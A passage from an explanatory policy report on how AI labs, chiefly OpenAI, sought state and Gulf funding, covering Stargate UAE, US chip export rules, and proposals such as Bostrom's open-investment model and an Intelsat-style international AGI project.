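| Financial return | Yes, up to a cap | None reported | Profit from resale |
| Technology before AGI | Preferred partner for selling it | None reported | None reported |
| Use of AGI | Outside its licences, according to OpenAI | Yes, on unsettled terms | Yes, for a set amount of time |
| Influence over OpenAI | Supplied its computing; reportedly could block mergers | Never settled | None reported |
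| Right to pass on the claim | Governed by contract | Never settled | Free resale |

Microsoft could profit even if OpenAI never built AGI, because it could sell the technology OpenAI developed along the way and it gained a large customer for its cloud business. This made Microsoft much easier to persuade than a state that would have paid only for AGI.

The deal also avoided the worst dangers of a sale to governments. Microsoft was subject to American law and had no army, and its investment did not give China or Russia a new reason to attack. OpenAI still gave up some independence, because by 2019 it relied on Microsoft for both money and computers. In 2016, Musk had insisted that Microsoft and OpenAI each be free to leave a much smaller computing contract.

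A great power would probably have asked for at least as much control as Microsoft got. If China had held the same veto, it could have stopped OpenAI from merging with an American laboratory that was about to build AGI safely. OpenAI could have sued Microsoft in an American court for misusing its rights, but would have had little chance of enforcing a contract against the Chinese government.

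## 2023 to 2025: Gulf money and data centres abroad

By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI wanted far more computing power than Microsoft's first billion dollars had bought. Altman, who had wondered about Saudi funding in 2018, asked Gulf states to help pay for chip factories and data centres that OpenAI would share with other companies. The states would have invested in the buildings and machines, and none of the reports mentions their getting a claim on AGI.

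### ChipCo

In the weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he travelled to the Middle East to raise money for a company that would compete with Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the AI chip market. Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023) gives the project's code name as Tigris, and it also became known as ChipCo. Altman spoke to the Japanese investor SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. He wanted tens of billions of dollars for the chip company and a separate consumer device.

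The plan soon grew. Nine people close to the talks described it to the New York Times, whose article the Oman Observer republished as *Behind OpenAI’s audacious Pplan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). The United Arab Emirates (UAE) would fund several chip plants, at up to $43 billion each, which would reduce costs for manufacturers such as TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could sell more of them. OpenAI and others would install the chips in new data centres, some of them in the UAE, which had electricity to spare.

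According to two people briefed on the conversation, Altman told TSMC's executives that his vision would take $7 trillion, 36 chip plants and many years. They found this so absurd that they began calling him a "podcasting bro". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure* gives a range of $5 trillion to $7 trillion, and Daniel (2024) calculated that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. Even at $43 billion each, 36 plants would cost only about $1.5 trillion, so most of the money must have been for data centres, electricity and other equipment. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had ever considered multitrillion-dollar projects and said it was exploring projects worth hundreds of billions, though the whole industry might spend trillions over several decades.

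It is unclear how much OpenAI's directors knew. Fortune's sources said Altman's side ventures had complicated an already strained relationship with the board, which suggests some directors had heard of them. The sources did not say whether he had told the board about his talks with Gulf funds. Staff would have learned little from the official explanation. The board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid", while chief operating officer Brad Lightcap assured employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. Altman returned within days and continued to raise money.

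Altman told some investors that he could not go ahead without approval from the US government, according to TechCentral. A foreign stake might need clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such investments for national security risks. The committee had recently made a fund backed by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, sell its shares in Rain, a small chip startup that he had also backed, as 21st Century Chronicle reported. Data centres in the Gulf would also need export licences for their chips. Officials worried about putting the chip supply under foreign control and giving Abu Dhabi too much power in AI, according to The Decoder.

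The Biden administration never approved the plan. By September 2024 Altman had reduced his target to hundreds of billions of dollars and decided to seek officials' support by building in the United States first. At a White House meeting that month, he proposed American data centres costing $100 billion each and warned that if the United States did not work with the UAE, China would.

In 2017 Brockman had reportedly hoped that rivalry would make states pay, whereas Altman was now using it to persuade the US government to let another state pay. This was easier to defend, since Washington could refuse and no one was threatening to supply its enemies. But, as he reportedly had in 2017, Altman was asking officials to act on what a rival might do.

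### G42, Huawei and the route to China

American distrust centred on G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and controls MGX, a state-linked fund that invests in AI. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. A year later it extended the rules to the UAE and other countries because it feared that Chinese buyers would get the chips through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025).

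An intermediary could send the chips on to China, but it could also keep them in Abu Dhabi and rent them to a Chinese company over the internet, without customs officers seeing anything leave the country. G42 had also built part of its infrastructure with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company under US sanctions, and American officials feared that such equipment might give China access.

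*American National Security FOR SALE*, a 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats, gives the harshest public account of G42. It cites the Financial Times for the claim that US intelligence officials reportedly caught G42 providing technology that China used to improve its missiles. It cites Bloomberg for the claim that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another Abu Dhabi investment firm after promising to give them up. The Democrats had a political motive as opponents of President Trump, but they took most of these claims from press reports, and outsiders cannot check the underlying intelligence.

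Biden's officials treated G42's problems as fixable. G42 agreed to divest from Huawei, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in it. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes an accompanying agreement with binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists support for this deal among the Biden administration's important steps in the Gulf, even though the administration was also restricting chip sales there.

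The debate was mostly about China, but the UAE could also misuse AI on its own. According to the Senate Democrats, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had run a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. Checks to keep Chinese users off the chips would not prevent surveillance by the UAE itself.

### From capping chip exports to promoting them

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips freely, countries of concern such as China could buy none, and most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, faced caps. The rule also introduced the first US licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret.

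Nvidia, Microsoft and others objected strongly to the rule, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). The Trump administration dropped it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, while the president was touring the Gulf. Officials could still judge each large shipment under the 2023 licensing rules, but no fixed cap applied. Dropping the rule also ended its requirement for model weights, which left chip licences as Washington's main control over American AI companies' data centres in the Gulf.

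In July 2025 Trump went further and ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies could propose full packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign customers. The government, which had previously limited how much AI hardware friendly countries could buy, would now support the proposals it chose as priorities with diplomacy and tools such as loans and loan guarantees. Companies still had to obey export controls.

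Official approvals came more slowly than the announcements. A preliminary agreement in May 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In November the US Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42, about a third of its yearly share under that agreement, and the same number for Humain, a Saudi company (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Soliman (2026) calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy" in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*. The first chips had reached the UAE by May 2026.

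In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into A:5, a group of trusted countries in its export rules. The 2023 rules had exempted A:5 countries from the chip licence requirements, so unless US officials attached special conditions, they gave up much of their power to judge individual sales.

The Senate Democrats suspect that money influenced these decisions. They report that, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Tahnoon secretly agreed to buy 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business for $500 million. In May 2025 the business announced that MGX would use the business's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. The report lists ten later decisions that helped the UAE and raises the "possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The timing does not prove a bargain, and Trump's officials had other reasons to favour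 chip exports. But if Washington's approval is the main safeguard on such deals, it matters whether the people giving it stand to gain.

### Stargate UAE

A week after the president's visit, OpenAI announced a data centre in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE, after Stargate, its programme for building data centres in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The cluster will occupy part of a five-gigawatt campus planned by the two governments. The partners are G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

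Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, estimated that the full campus could hold 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips (The National, 2025). That implies about two kilowatts per chip, so the first 200 megawatts could run roughly 100,000 chips. By comparison, OpenAI had 600 much weaker chips in 2017.

Under the terms in the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus, American companies help operate it, and its computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and approved providers. OpenAI is to be the data centre's first customer, according to Reuters (2026). The UAE pays for construction and OpenAI pays to use the data centre, so the money flows in nearly the opposite direction from the countries plan.

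| | ChipCo as first proposed | Stargate UAE | OpenAI for Countries in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The UAE and other investors | The UAE through G42, with company partners; OpenAI as a customer | Depends on the country |
| What is built | Chip plants and data centres around the world | A one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi | Data centres in some countries |
| What the state gets | A return on its investment | ChatGPT nationwide, AI tools for public services, chips for G42 | Tools for schools or public services, local computing, or both |
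| Model weights | Not part of the reported plan | OpenAI controls access; location not announced | OpenAI controls access; location not announced |
| US approval | Possible investment review; chip licences | An agreement between governments; chip licences | Chip licences where the rules require them |

Early reports exaggerated what the UAE's residents would get. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the country would secure subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, for its whole population. OpenAI promised only to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" and give people "the ability to access" its technology, which does not commit anyone to paying for subscriptions.

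The state itself has become a substantial customer, through ordinary sales of an existing product. In November 2026 OpenAI and G42 announced a partnership with the national oil company, ADNOC, to use AI to plan production and manage logistics, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Abu Dhabi investment firms signed further agreements with OpenAI, some of which cover public administration.

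OpenAI has not announced whether it will keep model weights in Abu Dhabi, but it will almost certainly have to if the site runs its models. Chips need access to a model's weights to run it, so the weights must be on the local machines, even if they are encrypted when not in use. The US and UAE governments also want the campus to serve people within 2,000 miles with little delay, which means processing requests there rather than in America. The weights would then be on UAE territory, but the UAE would have no right to use or copy them.

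### Matching investment in the United States

Several reports, including one from Axios, state that the UAE agreed to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spends at home. Axios, citing one source, put the expected spending at $8 billion to $10 billion in each country. Two published documents, OpenAI's and *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025), mention "dual investments" but give no ratio. A White House fact sheet from 15 May 2025 gives a different formula, under which the UAE must invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own.

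Matching by size could cost the UAE much more or less than matching by money, depending on where construction and electricity are cheaper. A fund might also meet a spending target by buying shares in an existing American data centre, which would add no computing power unless the seller used the proceeds to build more.

The evidence therefore supports a promise of roughly equal investment, but not an enforceable dollar-for-dollar rule. In 2026 the UAE Embassy reported that the country was well ahead of its first-year targets for investing in the United States. Those targets are part of a much broader $1.4 trillion commitment, so being ahead of them does not show whether data-centre spending in the two countries has matched.

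The cost of the Abu Dhabi side is also uncertain. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports a figure 50% above the original forecast of about $20 billion. But the $20 billion that Axios reported covered both countries, and the new figure may cover the whole campus rather than only OpenAI's part. OpenAI's 2024 proposal put the cost of a five-gigawatt data centre with two million chips at $100 billion, so the minister's $30 billion would probably not pay for five gigawatts of computing, chips included.

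Whatever the ratio, the UAE's investment in America is partly the price of export permission. The Trump administration considered making this a general policy in 2026. According to Reuters, officials drafted a rule that might have required foreign countries to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees before importing 200,000 chips or more, but then withdrew it. Under such a rule, Washington would set part of the price of access, and much of the money would go to American data centres that the foreign state chose.

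### OpenAI for Countries outside the Gulf

Stargate UAE was the first deal under OpenAI for Countries, a programme OpenAI launched in May 2025 with the aim of signing ten partnerships. The programme was meant to help governments build "sovereign" AI, which runs on a country's own soil and under its laws. In its security policy for the programme, OpenAI says that partner nations also commit to investing in Stargate in the United States.

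Eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, but their deals had little in common. Estonia was buying ChatGPT Edu, a version for education, for its secondary schools, and could in principle replace it when the contract ended. In Norway, OpenAI was working with other companies on a data centre and planned to be its first customer. Norway, like the UAE, mainly contributed a place to build, but it was a democracy and a NATO member. South Korea was discussing a flood and drought warning system with OpenAI.

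The count of eleven therefore shows how widely OpenAI sells to governments, but it is a poor measure of how much computing power those governments fund. An agreement like Estonia's might bring in useful income without leading to any new data centres.

OpenAI presents the programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI and says that it is "rooted in democratic values", though hereditary monarchs rule its first partner, the UAE. The UAE can help OpenAI compete with China without being a democracy, but including it makes the programme more an alliance of American partners than an alliance of democracies. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, came closer to describing it this way when he told Axios that the company wanted to bring as many countries as possible onto "U.S. rails".

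### Anthropic's memo and the case for passive money

In 2017, Dario Amodei opposed selling AGI to Russia and China. In July 2025, he told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, according to a memo that WIRED's Kylie Robison obtained. He acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was not thrilled about it, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

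Amodei's main argument was that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the leading developers without money from the Middle East, which he estimated had $100 billion or more available for AI. He also explained that Anthropic had campaigned against large data centres in the region because companies gain so much from closer ties with Gulf states that, if no authority stops them, each goes further than the last. He wanted a purely financial investment that would give the Gulf states no data centres and no control over the company.

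Anthropic had reportedly refused Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. After the memo, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion investment round in September 2025, and MGX helped lead its $30 billion round in February 2026. OpenAI had taken money from MGX in 2024.

Passive investment differs from selling access. Like OpenAI's first investors in 2019, a shareholder with no special rights has a claim to money but not to the use of AI. In a dispute with Anthropic, Qatar could sell its shares but could not seize servers. US law on foreign investment similarly treats a small, purely passive stake more leniently than one that brings a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions.

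State investment in an AI company and state payment for access can both make a dangerous system arrive sooner, and both can make an authoritarian government richer if the company succeeds. A Gulf government that invests without receiving special rights can also still get access as an ordinary customer.

A passive investor may also gain influence without a contractual right to it. Amodei worried that the prospect of money in later rounds would give Gulf states "soft power" and make their requests harder to refuse. His answer was to accept what they would give without conditions and refuse if they asked for more. This is easiest while other investors are eager. A company that has planned its spending around the next Gulf investment may find it hard to refuse a request for a data centre, even though the previous contract did not promise one.

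The charge of hypocrisy against Anthropic is only partly fair, because Anthropic could consistently ask the government to forbid something and then do it when the government allowed every competitor to. But the memo weakens Amodei's position against OpenAI. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever reportedly argued that governments would get AGI anyway and that OpenAI might as well be paid. Amodei now accepted a milder version of this argument, that Gulf investors would fund advanced AI whether or not Anthropic took their money. His version is milder because the investors would receive a share of profits, which is much less dangerous than AGI.

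OpenAI has MGX as a shareholder, G42 as the builder of its data centre in Abu Dhabi, and the emirate's state companies as customers. The Abu Dhabi government controls or influences all of these companies, and it also controls the local police. In a dispute over one contract, it could use the other relationships to put pressure on OpenAI.

### Seizure and leaks

OpenAI promises that nobody will gain access to its systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. Its security policy mentions protection built into the hardware, strong encryption and measures against insiders. OpenAI says it will assess the risks of a new model before deploying it, and accepts that some advanced models may be unsuitable for some places. The policy is two pages long and gives no technical details, so outsiders cannot judge how well these measures would work.

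If Emirati police seized the data centre, they would get encrypted files, provided that the encryption worked and the staff had time to shut down the machines. They would also have the chips, and with enough skill they could use them to run another model, such as one whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's safeguards therefore protect its models better than they protect the computing power.

The UAE has strong reasons not to attempt a seizure. It relies on the United States for weapons and security, and it would lose support, spare parts and future shipments. At 500,000 chips a year, the five-gigawatt campus would take about five years to fill, so after a seizure in the second year the UAE would lose most of the chips it expected. This deterrent would weaken once the campus was full, but older chips lose value quickly, so the UAE would still want new ones.

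Leaks are harder to deter because the culprit may go unnoticed. Al Otaiba promised regular audits, checks by outside companies and oversight by both governments. The UAE Embassy said G42 was also piloting a voluntary system that uses cryptography to track the work done on its American chips and gives US partners a live view of who is using them. The system would be useful against a known Chinese company renting chips, but less so against a front company with convincing papers. The Senate Democrats also object that G42 is helping to write standards it will have to meet.

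This monitoring might not reveal the theft of model weights, since a thief could copy them without running any work on the chips. OpenAI can keep its most capable models out of Abu Dhabi, which is the most reliable protection because it does not depend on the host's good behaviour. But the UAE is paying for a leading AI centre, so OpenAI would have to decide whether to disappoint an investor, landlord and customer. OpenAI's policy does not give anyone outside the company the power to make that decision.

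### Iran's attack on Gulf data centres

Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026, soon after war broke out in the Gulf, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. An executive at a state-owned AI company said that work at Stargate UAE, a short distance from the danger zone, had never stopped and that the first phase was almost finished.

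If a drone or missile destroyed its machines, OpenAI would lose computing power, and so would every hospital, school or ministry in the region that relied on the site. Unlike theft, a strike would expose no secrets, and OpenAI presumably keeps copies of its models elsewhere. Encryption and background checks cannot stop a strike. Protection depends on air defence, which only governments can provide.

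In Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), Al Otaiba said that the UAE was reviewing its data centres and energy sites and would "close the gaps that were exposed". Thicker walls might protect individual buildings, but a campus covering ten square miles is easy to find, and an attacker could target its power supply. Several smaller sites would be safer but would lose some of the savings from building everything together.

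The chips may also make the region more dangerous. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University warned in 2025 that sending so many to Saudi Arabia and the UAE could make a nuclear agreement with Iran harder to reach. It also said the exports might conflict with the American law meant to preserve Israel's military advantage over its neighbours. Iran's attacks on the Gulf in 2026 show that an enemy may treat commercial data centres as targets, which makes the plans that Hendrycks and colleagues described for sabotaging rivals' AI projects look less theoretical. Iran had many reasons to strike, however, and the attacks do not show that AI caused the war.

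### Whether the Gulf would have turned to China

Supporters of the deals reply that refusing would only have sent the Gulf states to China. Lehane told Axios that only two countries could build AI infrastructure at scale. Huawei and SenseTime, both blacklisted Chinese companies, were already expanding in the region, according to CSIS's *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*. If the UAE had built its data centres with Chinese equipment, Washington could not have audited them or influenced who used them.

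But China could not have supplied a comparable campus in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably sell most or all of them in China. Even if Huawei had sent them all to Abu Dhabi, the UAE would have received fewer than half the chips per year planned under its agreement with Washington, and they would have been weaker than Nvidia's best. Chinese production may grow, so the argument will probably become stronger with time. In 2025 the UAE needed American chips more than the United States needed an Emirati campus, so Washington could have asked for stricter terms.

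The UAE could also have been offered something smaller. CSIS argued that AI companies should direct their larger ambitions towards building chip plants and data centres in the United States and partner countries. American companies could then have served Gulf customers over the internet, with a modest local site for sensitive data. The UAE would have had less control and prestige, and might also have bought some Chinese equipment. But a smaller site would have left fewer chips for the host to seize or Iran to bomb, and OpenAI could still have sold ChatGPT to the government.

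## 2025 to 2026: proposals for states to fund AI jointly

Anthropic wanted Gulf states to invest in it without gaining any say in its work. In July 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed letting everyone, including America's rivals, buy shares in the company that builds AGI. Foreign governments that invested would also get a vote. Other writers looked for a model in projects that states already run together: the European physics laboratory CERN, the International Space Station, and Intelsat, which built the first global satellite telephone network. Unlike the international forum for AI that Altman proposed in 2026, these schemes would have governments pay for the work together and share the results under agreed rules.

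### A company open to every government

The fullest example in Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) is a single American company called AGI Corp, whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Private investors, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds from anywhere could buy them. Rival governments could too, up to perhaps 20% for any one country. Bostrom also allows for several such companies. He thought the industry of mid-2025 already came close to that version, since anyone could buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and the leading chip designer.

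All shares would earn profits but carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone might buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could buy the other two classes. Founders might receive some Class C shares.

Suppose the company issues 90 Class A shares, nine Class B and one Class C, and every share earns the same profit. That makes 90 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,180 votes:

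| Invented holder | Shares | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state fund | 20 Class A | 20% | 1.7% |
| Japanese pension fund | 5 Class B | 5% | 4.2% |
| Founder | 1 Class C | 1% | 84.7% |

Bostrom wants both votes and profits to be widely spread. But under his structure, a rival state could buy as much of the company as the limit allows and still have almost no power.

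The American government would keep most of its usual authority over the company. It could forbid the release of a product it thought unsafe, halt work on more advanced models until they met a security standard, and vet technical staff to keep out spies. It could also subsidise the company or keep advanced chips from its competitors. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign owners to sell. Bostrom would like these promises written into laws and treaties, though he thinks informal pledges would be better than nothing.

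A shareholder would have no right to use the AGI. The company would choose its customers, and the US government could block a sale, so China might own a fifth of AGI Corp and still be unable to use its best product. Bostrom thinks fear of such restrictions could lead rivals to continue their own projects even if they held shares.

He still thinks shareholding would make them less desperate. A state that owns part of the leading company profits from its success and loses money if somebody sabotages it. The state's political and business elites may own shares too, which gives them a personal reason to oppose an attack. Voting shares would also give the state a peaceful way to influence what the company builds.

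The effect would probably be small. In the earlier invented example for the auction model, an American AGI was worth 10 to the United States and harmed China by 15. If the whole American gain were profit and China owned a fifth of the company, China would receive 2 and still be 13 worse off. Bostrom concedes that at present shares would certainly not persuade America's rivals to abandon their own efforts. He thinks shares might make those efforts less urgent, and might be the deciding factor if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe.

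### Intelsat's rules

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains why the United States chose to share a satellite network in the early 1960s when it could have built one alone. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements establishing Intelsat. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

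Votes at first depended on how much international telephone traffic each member was likely to have. Negotiators also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which favoured the United States because it included Hawaii and governed Guam. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members, which required some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

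A permanent treaty replaced these rules in 1973. Under it, a member's investment share normally equalled its share of use, measured by the charges it owed for the previous six months. A member that used 10% of the network contributed 10% of the capital and earned a return on it. Votes broadly followed these shares, but no board member could cast more than 40%, and any excess was split equally among the others. Important decisions normally needed support from at least four board members holding two-thirds of the votes, according to the treaty text published by the Government of Malta.

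Access to Intelsat was much more open than control of it. Its treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), required it to serve all parts of the world without discrimination and to charge every applicant the same rate for the same type of use. Members that didn't use the system still had to hold a share, but the minimum was only 0.05%.

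Some members were bitter enemies. India and Pakistan both committed to the permanent treaty in December 1971, the month they fought a war. China joined in 1977. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival system, Intersputnik, which remained small.

### CERN and the space station

Each CERN member state has one vote on the governing council, however much it pays. CERN's *Scale of contributions for 2011* based each country's payment on its net national income, and the laboratory revised the details of its method in December 2025. CERN's *Member States' Contributions* lists Belgium's payment for 2026 as 2.82% of the total, or 34.7 million Swiss francs, and Estonia's as 0.17%, or 2.1 million. Under the early text of CERN's convention in FCDO (1960), a country loses its vote if it falls too far behind with its payments, and it has no vote on an optional programme it does not help to fund.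 New members need the consent of every existing member, according to Uradni list (2025), Slovenia's official gazette.

CERN chooses experiments mainly on scientific merit, rather than selling members a fixed amount of time on its machines, and it publishes the results. This works for basic physics, where one country loses little if another learns the same thing, but it would work much less well for a militarily useful AI.

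CERN's funding is also small by the standards of AI. Belgium's figures imply that CERN's members together pay about 1.23 billion francs a year. At that rate, they would need more than 50 years to pay for one of the $100 billion data centres that OpenAI proposed in 2024.

The International Space Station, which OpenAI named as the nearest comparison for its 2017 talks, runs mostly on contributions in kind. Under their 1998 agreements, each partner supplies and maintains its own equipment. Russia keeps the use of its own modules. On the rest of the station, NASA has 76.6% of the research capacity, Japan 12.8%, the European Space Agency 8.3% and Canada 2.3%. The partners try to reach consensus, but NASA can generally decide if they fail. Russia stayed in the partnership after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so this kind of cooperation can survive serious hostility. But China never joined. In 2011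 the US Congress largely barred NASA from working with China, which built its own station.

### Three states and one data centre

Suppose that states A, B and C put $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion into a shared AI data centre. Under Intelsat's permanent rules, they would have paid these sums because they used 60%, 30% and 10% of it. A's share of the votes would be capped at 40%, and its other 20 percentage points would be split equally between B and C, giving them 40% and 20%. Under CERN's rules, the payments would reflect national income, and a committee would divide the computing time according to the quality of the proposals. Use would not depend on payment, so the figures for use under CERN's rules are an assumption.

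| State | Paid | Use, Intelsat | Votes, Intelsat | Use, CERN | Votes, CERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60bn | 60% | 40% | 45% | 1 of 3 |
| B | $30bn | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1 of 3 |
| C | $10bn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 1 of 3 |

Three members can't meet Intelsat's requirement for four board members, but its two-thirds rule can still apply. A and B together have 80% of the votes, enough to pass any proposal, while either of them with C has only 60%. B therefore has the same veto as A for half the money, and C's 20% can't change any result. Under CERN's rules, B and C could win an ordinary vote against A, which paid for most of the machines. A great power would be unlikely to accept being outvoted like this on AGI.

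Intelsat recalculated the shares every March. If the AI project did the same, and C's use rose to 20% while A's fell to 50%, C would have to buy a 10% share of the project from A. That share would cost $10 billion if the machines had kept their value, but AI chips would probably have lost much of theirs.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty based on the satellite model. The note is tentative, and its author does not plan to continue this line of work, but it is unusually specific. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the AI.

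The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The project would reserve 10% for countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. It would divide half of this equally among those countries and half by population. Companies, individuals and later members could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. Members could buy advanced chips, while other countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted use of the models over the internet.

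A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Releasing a model or choosing the principles that govern its behaviour would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted in a vote, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds of the votes by itself. The main proposal would still require five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty attached to it omits the requirement for founders' agreement.

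### If the host takes over

In a later version of his paper, Bostrom argues that shares in a company would protect foreign partners better than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. Bostrom cites a promise the United States made to Britain during the Second World War to keep sharing atomic technology after the fighting ended. In 1946, once the bomb existed, Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense.

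But compensation may help little, as another of Bostrom's examples shows. In 1876–77 the US military seized the Black Hills of South Dakota, which a treaty had guaranteed to the Sioux. The Supreme Court ruled the taking illegal in 1980 and awarded the tribe $100 million. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land. A state that lost its stake in AGI would also want more than money, and would not want to wait a century for it. The US government can also freeze foreign assets in a crisis, as it did with the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

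Both proposals therefore add physical safeguards. They would spread data centres across several countries, so that no host could seize them all. Bostrom suggests giving a group of states cryptographic keys and building the machines to run only while enough of them send a regular signal. For example, any two-thirds of the group might be able to stop the machines, though no single state could. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. It would also split the encrypted model weights among the founders, if the technology allowed, and require two-thirds of the founders to agree to unlock them.

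These measures would impose heavy losses on a host that carried out an open seizure. However, a host that copied the weights while the model was running could then run it in data centres without kill switches. CERN (2017) lists inviolable premises and immunity from jurisdiction among its legal protections, but these are no stronger, since they work only while the host state respects them.

### How much control the money buys

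When Bostrom's paper appeared on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, one reader objected that whoever builds a superintelligence could make it serve them at the expense of the other shareholders. Bostrom replied that government officials and the heads of charities also misuse their positions. He described his model as a "dual veto", because a company's project would need approval from both the company and the host government, whereas a government project would need only the government's. The dual veto is a real check, but if the company were American, Americans would probably hold both vetoes. Foreign investors would have to rely on the votes they had bought.

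Another reader, who said they had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, disliked legitimising an enormous windfall for founders and early backers. Bostrom preferred to tax such gains rather than confiscate them afterwards, and suggested, for example, an extra 10% tax on gains above $1 trillion. But most of a company's tax would go to the country where it is based, and he accepted that this might lead other governments to prefer a model like Intelsat.

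More broadly, he replies that the realistic alternatives would exclude more people. If the United States nationalised AGI, the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere would own none of it. He compares world share ownership with an American state project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts the first at about 0.90 to 0.92 and the second at 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. Both figures are very high, and the first covers share ownership in general, so it is weak evidence of who would hold the votes in a company with a Class C.

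### Rivals who stay out

None of these arrangements stops a state from building its own AI. Bostrom doubts that a joint project modelled on CERN would have a commanding lead unless all the capable countries also agreed to ban rival projects, and he sees little political will for that. He grants that China might be more willing to close its laboratories for a project run by governments than for an American company, even one in which it held shares, but he thinks China is unlikely to do either soon.

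Forethought proposes inviting China to join later, and leaves Taiwan, the main producer of advanced chips, off the list of founders partly to make this easier. China would still have to accept an American majority and stop training frontier models outside the project. India and Pakistan could share telephone satellites because neither gave up much military strength by doing so, whereas China would give up far more by joining this project.

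Including more countries also makes secrets harder to keep. A reader of the forum post *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought that a joint project could hardly prevent the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make it undesirable. MacAskill and Hadshar's report suggested limiting full technical access to a small group of close allies. That would reduce the risk of theft but give everyone else less reason to trust the project.

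### Whether joint funding speeds up AI

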